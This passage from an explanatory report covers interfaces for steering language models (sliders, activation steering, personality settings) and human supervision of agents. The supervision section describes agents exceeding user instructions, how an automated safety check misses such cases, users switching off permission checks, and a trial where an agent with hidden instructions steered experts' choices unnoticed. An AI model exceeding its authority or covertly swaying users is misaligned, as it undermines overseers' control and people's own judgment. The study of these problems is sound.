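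A model can also fill in what the user leaves out. In *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026), a language model expanded one-sentence requests into detailed prompts covering eight aspects of the task. The outputs met the stated goals about as well as outputs from prompts structured the way an expert would structure them, with no statistically significant difference. But no users reviewed the expansions, so the experiment can't show whether a particular person would have wanted the added details.

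Better models may give people more reason to write prompts carefully. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) compared people using two versions of the image generator DALL-E. The researchers also ran the prompts written for the older version on the newer one, to separate the effect of the better model from the effect of better prompts. A substantial share of the gain came from people rewriting their prompts to suit the newer model. The rewritten prompts helped much less on the older model, which could not make full use of the extra information.

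Assistants can also store what a user has told them, which saves the user from repeating it, but they may not notice when the user's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested models on long conversation histories in which a user's preference had changed. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra chose the current preference in 28.5% of its answers and the old one in 29.5%. Gemini 4 Argon chose the current preference in 63.5% and the old one in 19.5%. Cutting the history from about 117,000 tokens to about 5,300 did not help, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. Newer models have made the wording of a request less important, but users still have to know what they want and check what the system has assumed. Leaving something out matters more when an agent acts on the request before anyone sees the result.

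### Pointing at the part to change

To soften one sentence by prompting, the reviewer has to describe which sentence to change, how to change it and what to leave alone. Direct manipulation replaces much of this description with pointing. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term for interfaces that keep the object of interest in view, let people act on it physically and make each action quick, visible and reversible.

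Masson and colleagues applied these principles to a language model in a system called DirectGPT. A user selects a passage and types a short instruction, such as "synonym". The model receives the surrounding text for context but rewrites only the selection. The software then puts the result back in place, so the rest of the document cannot change even if the model follows instructions badly. Users can also drag a word or shape into a prompt instead of describing it, undo a change, and reuse an earlier prompt as a toolbar button.

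In the experiment, 12 people with experience of ChatGPT and programming edited prose, code and simple drawings. Each used both DirectGPT and a copy of ChatGPT's interface, both of which used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Average per task | ChatGPT copy | DirectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 min 57 s | 56 s |
| Number of prompts | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Words per prompt | 20 | 6 |
| Closeness to target, rated by participants (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.8 |

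Participants reached the three-minute limit on 35% of tasks with the ChatGPT copy and 8% with DirectGPT, so the table probably understates the difference in time. Closeness ratings were better with DirectGPT for prose and drawings. For code, the difference was 0.1 points and could have been due to chance, though participants finished about 27 seconds sooner with DirectGPT.

Three quarters of the tasks called for local edits, which suit this kind of interface. For the rest, such as putting a whole passage into the future tense, participants typed ordinary prompts without selecting anything. A local edit can also make the text inconsistent, for example if the reviewer moves the deadline in one paragraph and the closing paragraph still gives the old date. Newer models are probably better at changing only what someone asks them to, which would reduce DirectGPT's advantage, but pointing at a sentence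 would still be quicker than describing where it is.

### Alternatives and temperature

People can often recognise a better version without being able to describe it, so an interface can offer several to choose from. Offering several may also keep users from fixating on the first. Subramonyam and colleagues cite research showing that people become attached to early solutions, and warn that a user may keep refining the first output when a quite different one would have been better.

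Comparing drafts takes a lot of reading. Ten drafts of a 150-word letter contain 1,500 words, and they may differ in only a few phrases that matter. Interfaces for comparison therefore mark what has changed between versions or arrange the versions by the settings that produced them. These aids are popular in experiments. In a study of writing with sliders, described below, 13 of 16 participants used a view that highlighted the changes, and nine kept it open throughout.

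Alternatives are easy to produce because a language model normally picks each token at random, according to its probabilities. Temperature, a setting that developers can often adjust, controls how far this choice favours the likeliest tokens. The model divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all possible tokens. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

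| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the top token almost every time. At moderately low temperatures, the small chance of picking a different token at each step adds up. If 20 tokens in a row had these scores, the chance of picking the top one every time would be about 6% at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.03% at 1. One different token can change everything that follows. Masson and colleagues note that some variation remains even at low temperatures.

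Temperature is a poor match for what most people want to adjust. It applies to every token, so a setting high enough to vary the greeting in the reviewer's letter also makes a wrong digit in the invoice number more likely. A low temperature doesn't make a model's output more truthful. If the top-scoring token in the example is a false date, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of the error from 67% to 87%.

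### Tone and personality settings

Assistants now offer settings with more familiar names. ChatGPT users can choose a personality, such as Professional, Friendly, Candid or Cynical. They can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that these options launched on 19 December 2025. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says only that the assistant "will try to follow" the chosen style.

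According to OpenAI, these personality settings affect how ChatGPT talks to the user, but not necessarily the texts it writes for them. A reviewer who selects Friendly to soften the letter may therefore get a friendly introduction followed by the same stern letter. Saved memories and instructions in the conversation can also override the personality. The menu doesn't show which of these took precedence in a given reply, so the user may not know what to change.

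There is some evidence that people get roughly the behaviour they set. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people adjusted a chatbot's traits for different tasks, and most reported experiencing the traits as intended. One said that more "Decency" had changed the chatbot from "borderline rude" to "respectful". Others noticed no consistent change. A TechRadar reviewer who spent a weekend with ChatGPT's settings reported that they worked instantly (*ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*). But people who have just asked for warmth may perceive it even if the setting didn't change the reply, so reports like these are weaker evidence than ratings from people who don't know the setting.

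Tests on models avoid that problem. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that language models reliably follow preset personality levels, but the situation can shift the result. When researchers set GPT-4o mini, an older model, to be highly extraverted and placed it in a scenario about divorce, its extraversion score fell by 3.3 points. With extraversion set low, the score rose by 0.7. Some of this difference may arise because a score near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

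The defaults also change between model versions. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured 40 personality traits in successive models and found about twice as much variation between ChatGPT versions as between Gemini or Anthropic models. Because "More" and "Less" are relative to the default, the same setting may produce a different tone after an update.

People also probably don't want one tone for everything. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews studies of how assistants communicate, and in most of them the better style depended on the request, the situation or what the user already knew. When people could adjust a chatbot themselves, they set empathy highest for conversations about wellbeing and lowest for coding, so a single setting for every chat can't match both preferences.

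### Adding a direction inside the model

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which each of its layers updates. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

In this formula, h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction associated with some quality, and α sets the strength. One way to find a direction for formality is to average the activations for formal texts and subtract the average for informal ones. A positive α then pushes the output towards formality, and a negative α pushes it away from formality. A developer can connect α to a slider without retraining the model.

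Choosing the strength is difficult. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool whose sliders run from −1.5 to 1.5, where α is the slider's value multiplied by the length of h. If a model had only two activations, h = (3, 4), the length of h would be 5. With a direction v = (1, 0), a slider value of 0.2 would add 1 to the first activation and give (4, 4), while 1.5 would add 7.5 and give (10.5, 4). The larger addition is longer than h, so it could drown out the information h held about the letter's content.

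In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues measured this trade-off in five small open models. They steered recommendations for restaurants, gifts and trips between opposites such as budget and luxury. Stronger steering moved the answers further in the intended direction, but quality dropped outside a working range that differed between models. They detected the drop through perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model and rises when the writing breaks down. In their interface, a slider marked from −100 to 100 covers only the working range, so users can't reach settings that produce nonsense.

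Some qualities are hard to steer at any strength. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that steering effects vary widely between behaviours and are often unreliable or even the opposite of what was intended. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tests 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deception, because developers lack guidance on which behaviours can be steered. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so outside developers cannot add such sliders to a closed model.

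### Sliders in use

Bo and colleagues asked 14 people to rate their preferences and then plan gifts, trips and meals with four chatbots. One chatbot responded only to prompts, and the other three also used steering. The table shows how closely each chatbot's answers correlated with people's ratings, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

| Chatbot | How the person sets the strength | Correlation with stated preference |
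|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | No steering | 0.11 |
| Slider | Moves it at any time | 0.46 |
| Calibration | Chooses between pairs of replies before starting | 0.59 |
| Learning | The system adjusts it after complaints in the chat | 0.26 |

The figures for prompting and learning were too low to rule out chance. The ranking of the steered versions is also uncertain because there were so few participants. The comparison favours steering because each slider matched the one preference the researchers were measuring, while a person using the prompt-only chatbot might not have thought to mention their budget.

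The calibration chatbot did well even though the strength it settled on had almost no correlation (0.04) with the answers it went on to give. One participant's choices led it to −75, a strong preference for cheap gifts, but the participant then repeatedly asked for more expensive ones. Typed requests could evidently overcome a badly set direction, so it matters that users can still type.

Mallavarapu and Gu also used steering, but for users who don't know which slider they need. Their system, DimSteer, generates 30 responses to a prompt and finds up to three directions in which the activations vary most. Another language model compares texts from the two ends of each direction and names it, for example "Formality" or "Urgency". In an earlier evaluation, 73% of these dimensions matched a change people had asked for, but they covered only 44% of what people wanted. Users can therefore name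 a missing dimension and have the system build a slider for it.

Sixteen people revised short texts with these sliders and with ordinary prompts, using the same small model. Tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 with prompts, even though the model needed about 15 seconds to produce a text for each new slider position. The median effort rating on a seven-point scale was 2 with sliders and 6 with prompts, and ratings of success were about the same. Everyone agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 of the 16 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One person, who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable, found a slider called "Dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". These answers are good evidence for the gulf of envisioning, though they rely on people's guesses about what they would have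 written.

The sliders also changed things their labels did not describe. Participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 to the statement that sliders changed only what the labels described. Nine people felt more in control with sliders and seven with prompts. For their own writing, eight preferred sliders and eight preferred prompts. The researchers had asked people to rely on sliders in the slider half of the study, and several said they wanted both. Nobody independently judged the finished texts, so it is unclear whether the quicker method produced equally good writing.

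### Controls generated for the task

DimSteer's sliders are an example of a generated interface, in which software creates controls for the task at hand, so a developer doesn't have to predict that someone will need a slider for the discomfort of a storm. The controls don't have to come from inside the model. In a small follow-up, eight people compared the names of DimSteer's sliders with names suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary chat model. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons, but judged the individual suggestions useful about equally often, 81% and 84% of the time. DimSteer's names were more often both useful and unexpected (29% compared with 17%). Much of the benefit might therefore come from having suitable sliders, whatever their source, but this can't be determined from a comparison of names alone.

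*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates controls from the user's prompt. If a user types "Write a friendly letter in three paragraphs with a table of dates", the software can turn "friendly" into a slider, "three" into a counter and "with a table of dates" into a switch. It can also suggest preferences that the user hasn't mentioned.

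The counter simply changes the number in the prompt. For the slider, the system calculates each possible token's probability with and without the word "friendly" and exaggerates the difference:

log p(λ) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

The slider sets λ between 0 and 3. If "friendly" triples the probability of "delighted" from 2% to 6%, then at λ = 2 the system applies that factor twice, which gives 18% before it rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. At λ = 3, the figure before rescaling is 54%, and the letter might become gushing. This method needs no prepared direction, so it works for any phrase, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

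Zhang and colleagues' method also gives finer control than writing a number into the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". Ideally, each step on a seven-point scale would raise the perceived strength of a quality by one point. They measured an average rise of 0.61 points per step with their method and 0.32 with numbers in the prompt. A language model gave most of these ratings, and its agreement with human raters was moderate.

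In a user study of these controls, 12 people tried to reproduce target texts, either with the controls or by prompting alone. Each target had four required qualities, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Raters who didn't know which interface had produced a text found an average of 3.6 of the four qualities in texts made with the controls and 3.3 in those made by prompting alone. One participant described the trouble with prompting: "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%."

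Participants created more sliders than any other type of control, and sliders accounted for 86% of all adjustments. They still had to learn what the positions meant, and one person first moved a slider to its maximum to see where the limit was. Eight of the 12 participants preferred plain prompts for simple, well-defined tasks, where setting up controls takes more effort than it saves. A reviewer who needs one letter would probably type a prompt, while a slider is more useful to someone who sends forty letters a week, each with a different degree of firmness.

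### Feeling in control

A control can make people feel that they are steering a system when it has little or no effect. The misleadingly labelled controls on Norman's refrigerator had a similar fault. This kind of fault is harder to notice in a language model because the model picks tokens at random. If a warmth slider were connected to nothing, the model would still write a different letter each time the user moved it, and a user who expected more warmth could easily find some.

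The experiments with sliders show that people can feel more or less in control than they are. Zhang and colleagues' participants rated their sense of control at 6.3 out of 7 with the generated controls and 4.1 with prompts, but the share of target qualities they achieved was only seven percentage points higher with the controls. In Bo and colleagues' study, the answers matched people's preferences better with steering, but ratings of control did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

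None of these studies included a disconnected slider, so they can't show how much of the feeling of control came from simply having a slider to move. A researcher could give one to half of the participants and compare the ratings. The researcher could measure the working slider's effect on the outputs separately by asking other people to read pairs of outputs and guess which one came from the higher setting. If they were right only half the time, the slider would not be making a difference that readers could see.

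Interfaces can also help users check what a control does. Zhang and colleagues' system highlights the words that each control made more or less likely. When the researchers moved a slider, the probability of highlighted words changed in the predicted direction 81% of the time, compared with 67% for words without a highlight. The highlights are a useful hint about the slider's effect, but they are still wrong for nearly one highlighted word in five.

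## Supervising agents that work on their own

When the claims reviewer changes a draft letter with a prompt or a slider, they can still read it and reconsider before it goes out. An agent may send the letter itself, so a reviewer who hands over a whole claim has to decide when to check the agent's work as well as what to check for.

### One task from request to result

Suppose the reviewer types, "Check whether this claim duplicates the one we paid in March, and deal with it." The agent answers with a plan to compare the two claims, hold the payment, ask the clinic for its records and write a summary. The reviewer removes the hold from the plan, since the clinic is small and may have a good explanation, and tells the agent to start. The agent opens the March claim and finds the same invoice number but a different date of treatment. It checks the clinic's other claims for the same pattern,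 drafts a letter requesting the records and asks for permission to send it. The reviewer approves, and five minutes later the agent's summary says that the claim is probably a duplicate and that the records have been requested.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Their own words | Anything they think to mention |
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Any step, before it happens |
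| Actions | A running log | Stop the agent or correct its course |
| Permission request | One action, waiting | Approve or refuse it |
| Result | The summary and the letter | Whatever they can still undo |

The reviewer has the most power over the task at the start, when they know least about it. They know much more by the end, but they can change less because the clinic already has the letter.

The agent made some choices that the reviewer had not specified and that did not appear in the plan or the permission request. It searched only the past twelve months of the clinic's claims, and it wrote to the clinic without asking the patient whether there had been two visits. The reviewer would have to read the log to find these choices.

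Supervising an agent can involve a lot of reading. In coding, one prompt sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The agent writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take about ten minutes to read. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder, but most found the logs illegible. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, though they could not plan around a run that might end "within five seconds, or like an hour".

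The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this kind of job supervisory control. He divided it into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, stepping in, and learning from what happened. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies his framework to 20 software developers who use coding agents. Unlike a plant operator, an agent's user is usually trying to get their own work done while supervising. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes this conflict.

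### Approval fatigue

When an agent asks permission before every step, the person supervising it may get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

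Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If one request in 200 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.5% of requests. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

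Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, a second model that decides whether an action may go ahead, and it blocked 89% of them. The check blocked 800 commands that a person approved. It missed 116 commands, and a person blocked six of those, so adding a person to review every request would have caught only about one in twenty of them.

A destructive command in the test environment could not damage anything the testers cared about, and they would probably be more careful with their own files. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. But the gap between 14% and 89% is large, and the decline over a session fits Bainbridge's irony about watching a machine that rarely fails.

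Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. About half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Unless the number of requests was reduced, these users would realistically see none.

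### Asking less often

One alternative is to ask the user only about steps that can't be undone. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because developers can restore earlier versions. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to an automated check, which looks for anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking for approval.

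The check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the check to a wrong decision. In tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise deleting its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

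For the claims agent, reading records and drafting letters would need no approval, while sending a letter would. A payment hold is harder to classify because the insurer can lift it but can't undo the week a small clinic spent without the money. A designer can also make more actions reversible, for instance by keeping the agent's letters in an outbox until the evening.

Plan review moves the decision to the beginning. The reviewer reads four steps once instead of answering a question at each one, and can remove the hold before it affects anyone. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. These rates suggest that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but they don't measure how many dangers people caught, because rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better one.

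A plan can still be wrong, or too vague to reveal a bad choice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying bills. The quality of the plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how well users' trust matched the agent's reliability and how well user and agent performed together. The claims agent also couldn't have planned for the different treatment dates, because it found them only after it had started.

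Batched review moves the decision to the end of the agent's work. At Nuro, a self-driving company, agents run research overnight and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. This avoids many interruptions, but it works only if nothing irreversible happens overnight and the reviewer knows what to test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents whose work contained defects that caused no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although how often they found the defect varied considerably. A claims reviewer could similarly check the letter's address, amount and invoice number without checking whether the clinic had refunded the March payment.

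Agents can also decide when to ask the user. Anthropic trains its models to look up missing facts but to stop and ask about preferences or intent, which only the user can settle. This keeps users involved in the choices that matter most to them, provided that their answers reflect their own judgment.

### Who makes the judgment calls

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of that assumption.

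The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms, and its board was deciding whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board would extend the service only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%.

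The analysis in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Such a choice can determine the recommendation. If farms that took the advice grew 5% more per hectare but spent 4% more, their yield per unit of cost would rise by only about 1%, so the service would pass the board's test on the first measure and fail it on the second. Another decision was whether to compare the farms' productivity levels, adjusted for other differences, or their changes in productivity over time.

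For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips. On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

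Overreliance can't be measured here because neither option was wrong, but the agent's influence can, because a coin flip decided which option it favoured. Even if nine analysts in ten had preferred yield per hectare, the agent would have favoured that option only half the time. People who ignored the agent would therefore have agreed with it about 50% of the time, and any agreement above that is the agent's effect. People chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option just to oppose the agent, the option it favoured determined about 72% of the decisions. Half of the other 28% would have matched the agent by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86% agreement.

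Forming an opinion first only partly protected participants from the agent's influence. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. This suggests that cognitive forcing may not be enough when the AI then argues its case.

The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could have been due to chance. But its positions on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through earlier technical choices, so a supervisor who examines only the recommendation would be too late to catch most of that influence.

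Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may sound, because people normally explain a choice by giving their reasons without saying who suggested them, and participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. But a manager reading these justifications would have had little way of knowing that the agent had influenced them.

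The trial doesn't show that anyone decided badly. Herdağdelen and colleagues couldn't tell who was convinced by the argument from who simply went along, and going along is reasonable when both options are sound and the cooperative is imaginary. An analyst with a career or a real farm at stake might resist more. The trial had only 50 participants and one kind of task, and its agent argued for a side more deliberately than an ordinary assistant might. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though the late registration doesn't easily explain an effect as large as 72 points.

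The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that had right answers. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious errors of method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. These gains give employers a reason to have every analyst use the agent, but a widely used model may favour the same option every time, unlike the agents in the trial, whose preferences were set by coin flip. Ten teams could then reach the same conclusion with the model's help and appear to have confirmed it independently. The researchers suggest that agents should give the strongest case for both sides, or ask for the user's view first.

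### Showing the choices nobody asked for

Unlike the analysts, a user may not know that there is a decision to make. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the price against the website, finds it correct and tells the agent to buy. At the entrance, the teacher is charged extra because the agent had assumed that every child lived in the state. The price was a valid answer to the question, and a more accurate agent could have given the same one.

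Pu and colleagues built Sidecar to reveal such assumptions while the agent is still working. Sidecar is a second chat beside the agent's own that monitors what the agent is doing and lists decisions the user's prompt never specified, such as the formula a party-planning app uses to calculate how many dishes guests should bring. It also suggests ideas to explore. Users can ask Sidecar questions and draft their next instruction there, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work.

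In the study, 16 employees of a large technology company made short videos or small web applications, once with Sidecar and once without it. Typical waits lasted just over a minute in both conditions.

| During the waits | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time away from the agent's tab | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Felt that their attention was fragmented (median, out of 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
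| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of (median, out of 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With Sidecar, six participants discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still running, early enough to intervene. One of them noticed what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same participant hadn't understood the agent's work until seeing the finished screen.

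The doubled mental demand came partly from thinking about the task, which participants welcomed, and partly from working out what the suggestions meant. Participants found suggestions tiring when they looked too far ahead or came too quickly. A designer with no coding background got questions about an algorithm she had been happy to leave to the agent, when she would have preferred to hear about fonts and spacing. Several participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code.

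The results come from logs, ratings and interviews, so they don't show whether the finished apps and videos were better. Staying on the page also doesn't mean that participants caught mistakes. The comparison condition offered no extra help, so some of the benefit may have come from having a second chat to think in. Five participants said novelty contributed to their interest.

Agentic Path Maps show alternatives after the agent has finished. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a version in which each column of a chart showed one defensible way of analysing the same data, including the choices involved and the result. They gave two questions to each of 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants saw a single analysis for one question and three or nine for the other, and stated their beliefs about the answer before and after seeing the analyses.

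The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. When people saw several analyses instead, their weight of advice on extreme results was 0.28 lower, so someone who began with an estimate of 10 and saw a result of 20 would have moved 2.8 less towards it. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the defensible results, though the size of that effect is less certain. They spent about 138 seconds longer reading and, on nine-point scales, rated the task 0.67 points more complex and the presentation 0.41 points harder to follow. Two thirds still preferred the version with several analyses.

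Reading nine analyses had no clear advantage over reading three. With nine, people gave slightly less weight to extreme results and took about 26 seconds longer, but the study had so few participants that both differences could be due to chance. Three seems like a sensible starting point for designers, since the other six add reading for an uncertain benefit.

A typical user would probably benefit less than the experiment suggests, because an agent that picks one analysis will not always pick the most extreme one. Researchers also prepared the alternatives by hand, and an agent has more trouble finding alternatives that are all defensible. Running several versions takes more computation and is impossible for some tasks. For example, the claims agent can compare two ways of searching the clinic's records, but it can't send two different letters and show the reviewer which one worked better.

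Still, people rarely come up with the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific different model or variable. *Atlas* (2026) describes a related interface that shows which directions an agent considered and dropped. Users gave it a median rating of 6.0, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary log, and some said the dropped directions were much harder to find in the log.

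### How far expertise protects

An obvious safeguard is to have an expert supervise the agent. The largest set of evidence on this is Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classified them by who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

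The model also rated each user's expertise in the subject of the task, such as accounting, law or programming. One prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices abandoned 19% of sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% for the others. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind, value and subject, so experts choosing easier work doesn't fully explain these gaps.

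These logs support the idea that expertise helps people steer an agent and recover when it fails. They are weaker evidence about errors that nobody notices, since a session with a hidden defect and passing tests would count as a success. The expertise ratings also depend partly on the outcome. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and a session that goes well for other reasons can make its user look more expert. The trial with the farming cooperative is a reason to interpret the 70% figure cautiously too. An analyst who typed "use yield per hectare" would probably get credit for that decision, even though a coin flip had determined what the agent recommended.

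Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied errors that people may miss. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud while using an agent on a real hiring test for data scientists. The task was to predict which employees would leave, from data that did not record who had left. When the researchers gave the task to an agent in a single prompt, it made up a substitute measure of leaving, then predicted that measure from the same variables that defined it. If "likely to leave" is defined as working long hours, for example, a model given people's hours will predict it almost perfectly. The agent's model was over 90% accurate, but this did not show that it could predict who would leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

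Experts understood their own work better than novices did, averaging 51% on questions about it compared with 22%. Two experts and no novices recognised the circular reasoning in their model. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had passed the whole job to three subordinate agents and run out of time before looking at what they produced. Knowing the field helped only those who used it to check the work.

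Checking also took time. Participants who understood their work well had completed 30% of the task on average, while those who understood it poorly had completed 76%. Two designers submitted complete notebooks but could answer none of the questions about them. People who trusted the agent more were more confident in the result, but their work was no better. The sample was small. Participants also had only 30 minutes for a test that normally allows several days, so people with more time might be able to both finish the work and understand it.

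This may explain why experts look more productive in the logs than in the laboratory. In the logs, success meant finishing with visible evidence that the work had succeeded. The think-aloud study also measured whether people could explain what they had made, and its time limit put anyone who stopped to work that out at a disadvantage. Experts in the logs were also probably working on their own projects, where they already knew what a wrong answer would look like.

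Expertise seems to give the least protection on questions with no right answer. In the trial, none of experience, self-rated skill or education reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家. An expert can spot an error such as an impossible accuracy figure, but neither of the options the agent recommended was wrong. All 50 participants were practitioners, so the trial compared experts with different levels of experience and can't show how novices would have behaved.

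There is less evidence from workplaces, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI outside controlled experiments. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, summarised in *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), found that experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also monitored it actively. This is consistent with experts delegating for longer stretches and knowing when to check, though it doesn't show how many mistakes they caught.

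*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used for exercises. Each week, every tutor read at least five anonymous conversations and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors all knew the subject well enough to teach it, but they found it difficult that the work was repetitive, that they had little contact with the students or each other, and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

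The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more stimulating, and a way to share conversations, which gave them a sense of working together. Tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered. The team used it only once to update the assistant, because the lecturer had wanted to check its quality before students saw any effects. The study examined how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. A message telling the claims reviewer that last month's corrections prevented 40 false alarms might well keep them reading carefully, but the insurer can show it only if somebody has used the corrections.

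## Tools for looking inside a model

The claims reviewer's corrections are useful only if a developer can work out why the model went wrong. Developers, auditors and researchers do this with their own interfaces, which show much more of a system than the reviewer's screen does. Most of these users have technical training, but they too misread what the interfaces show.

### Attribution charts

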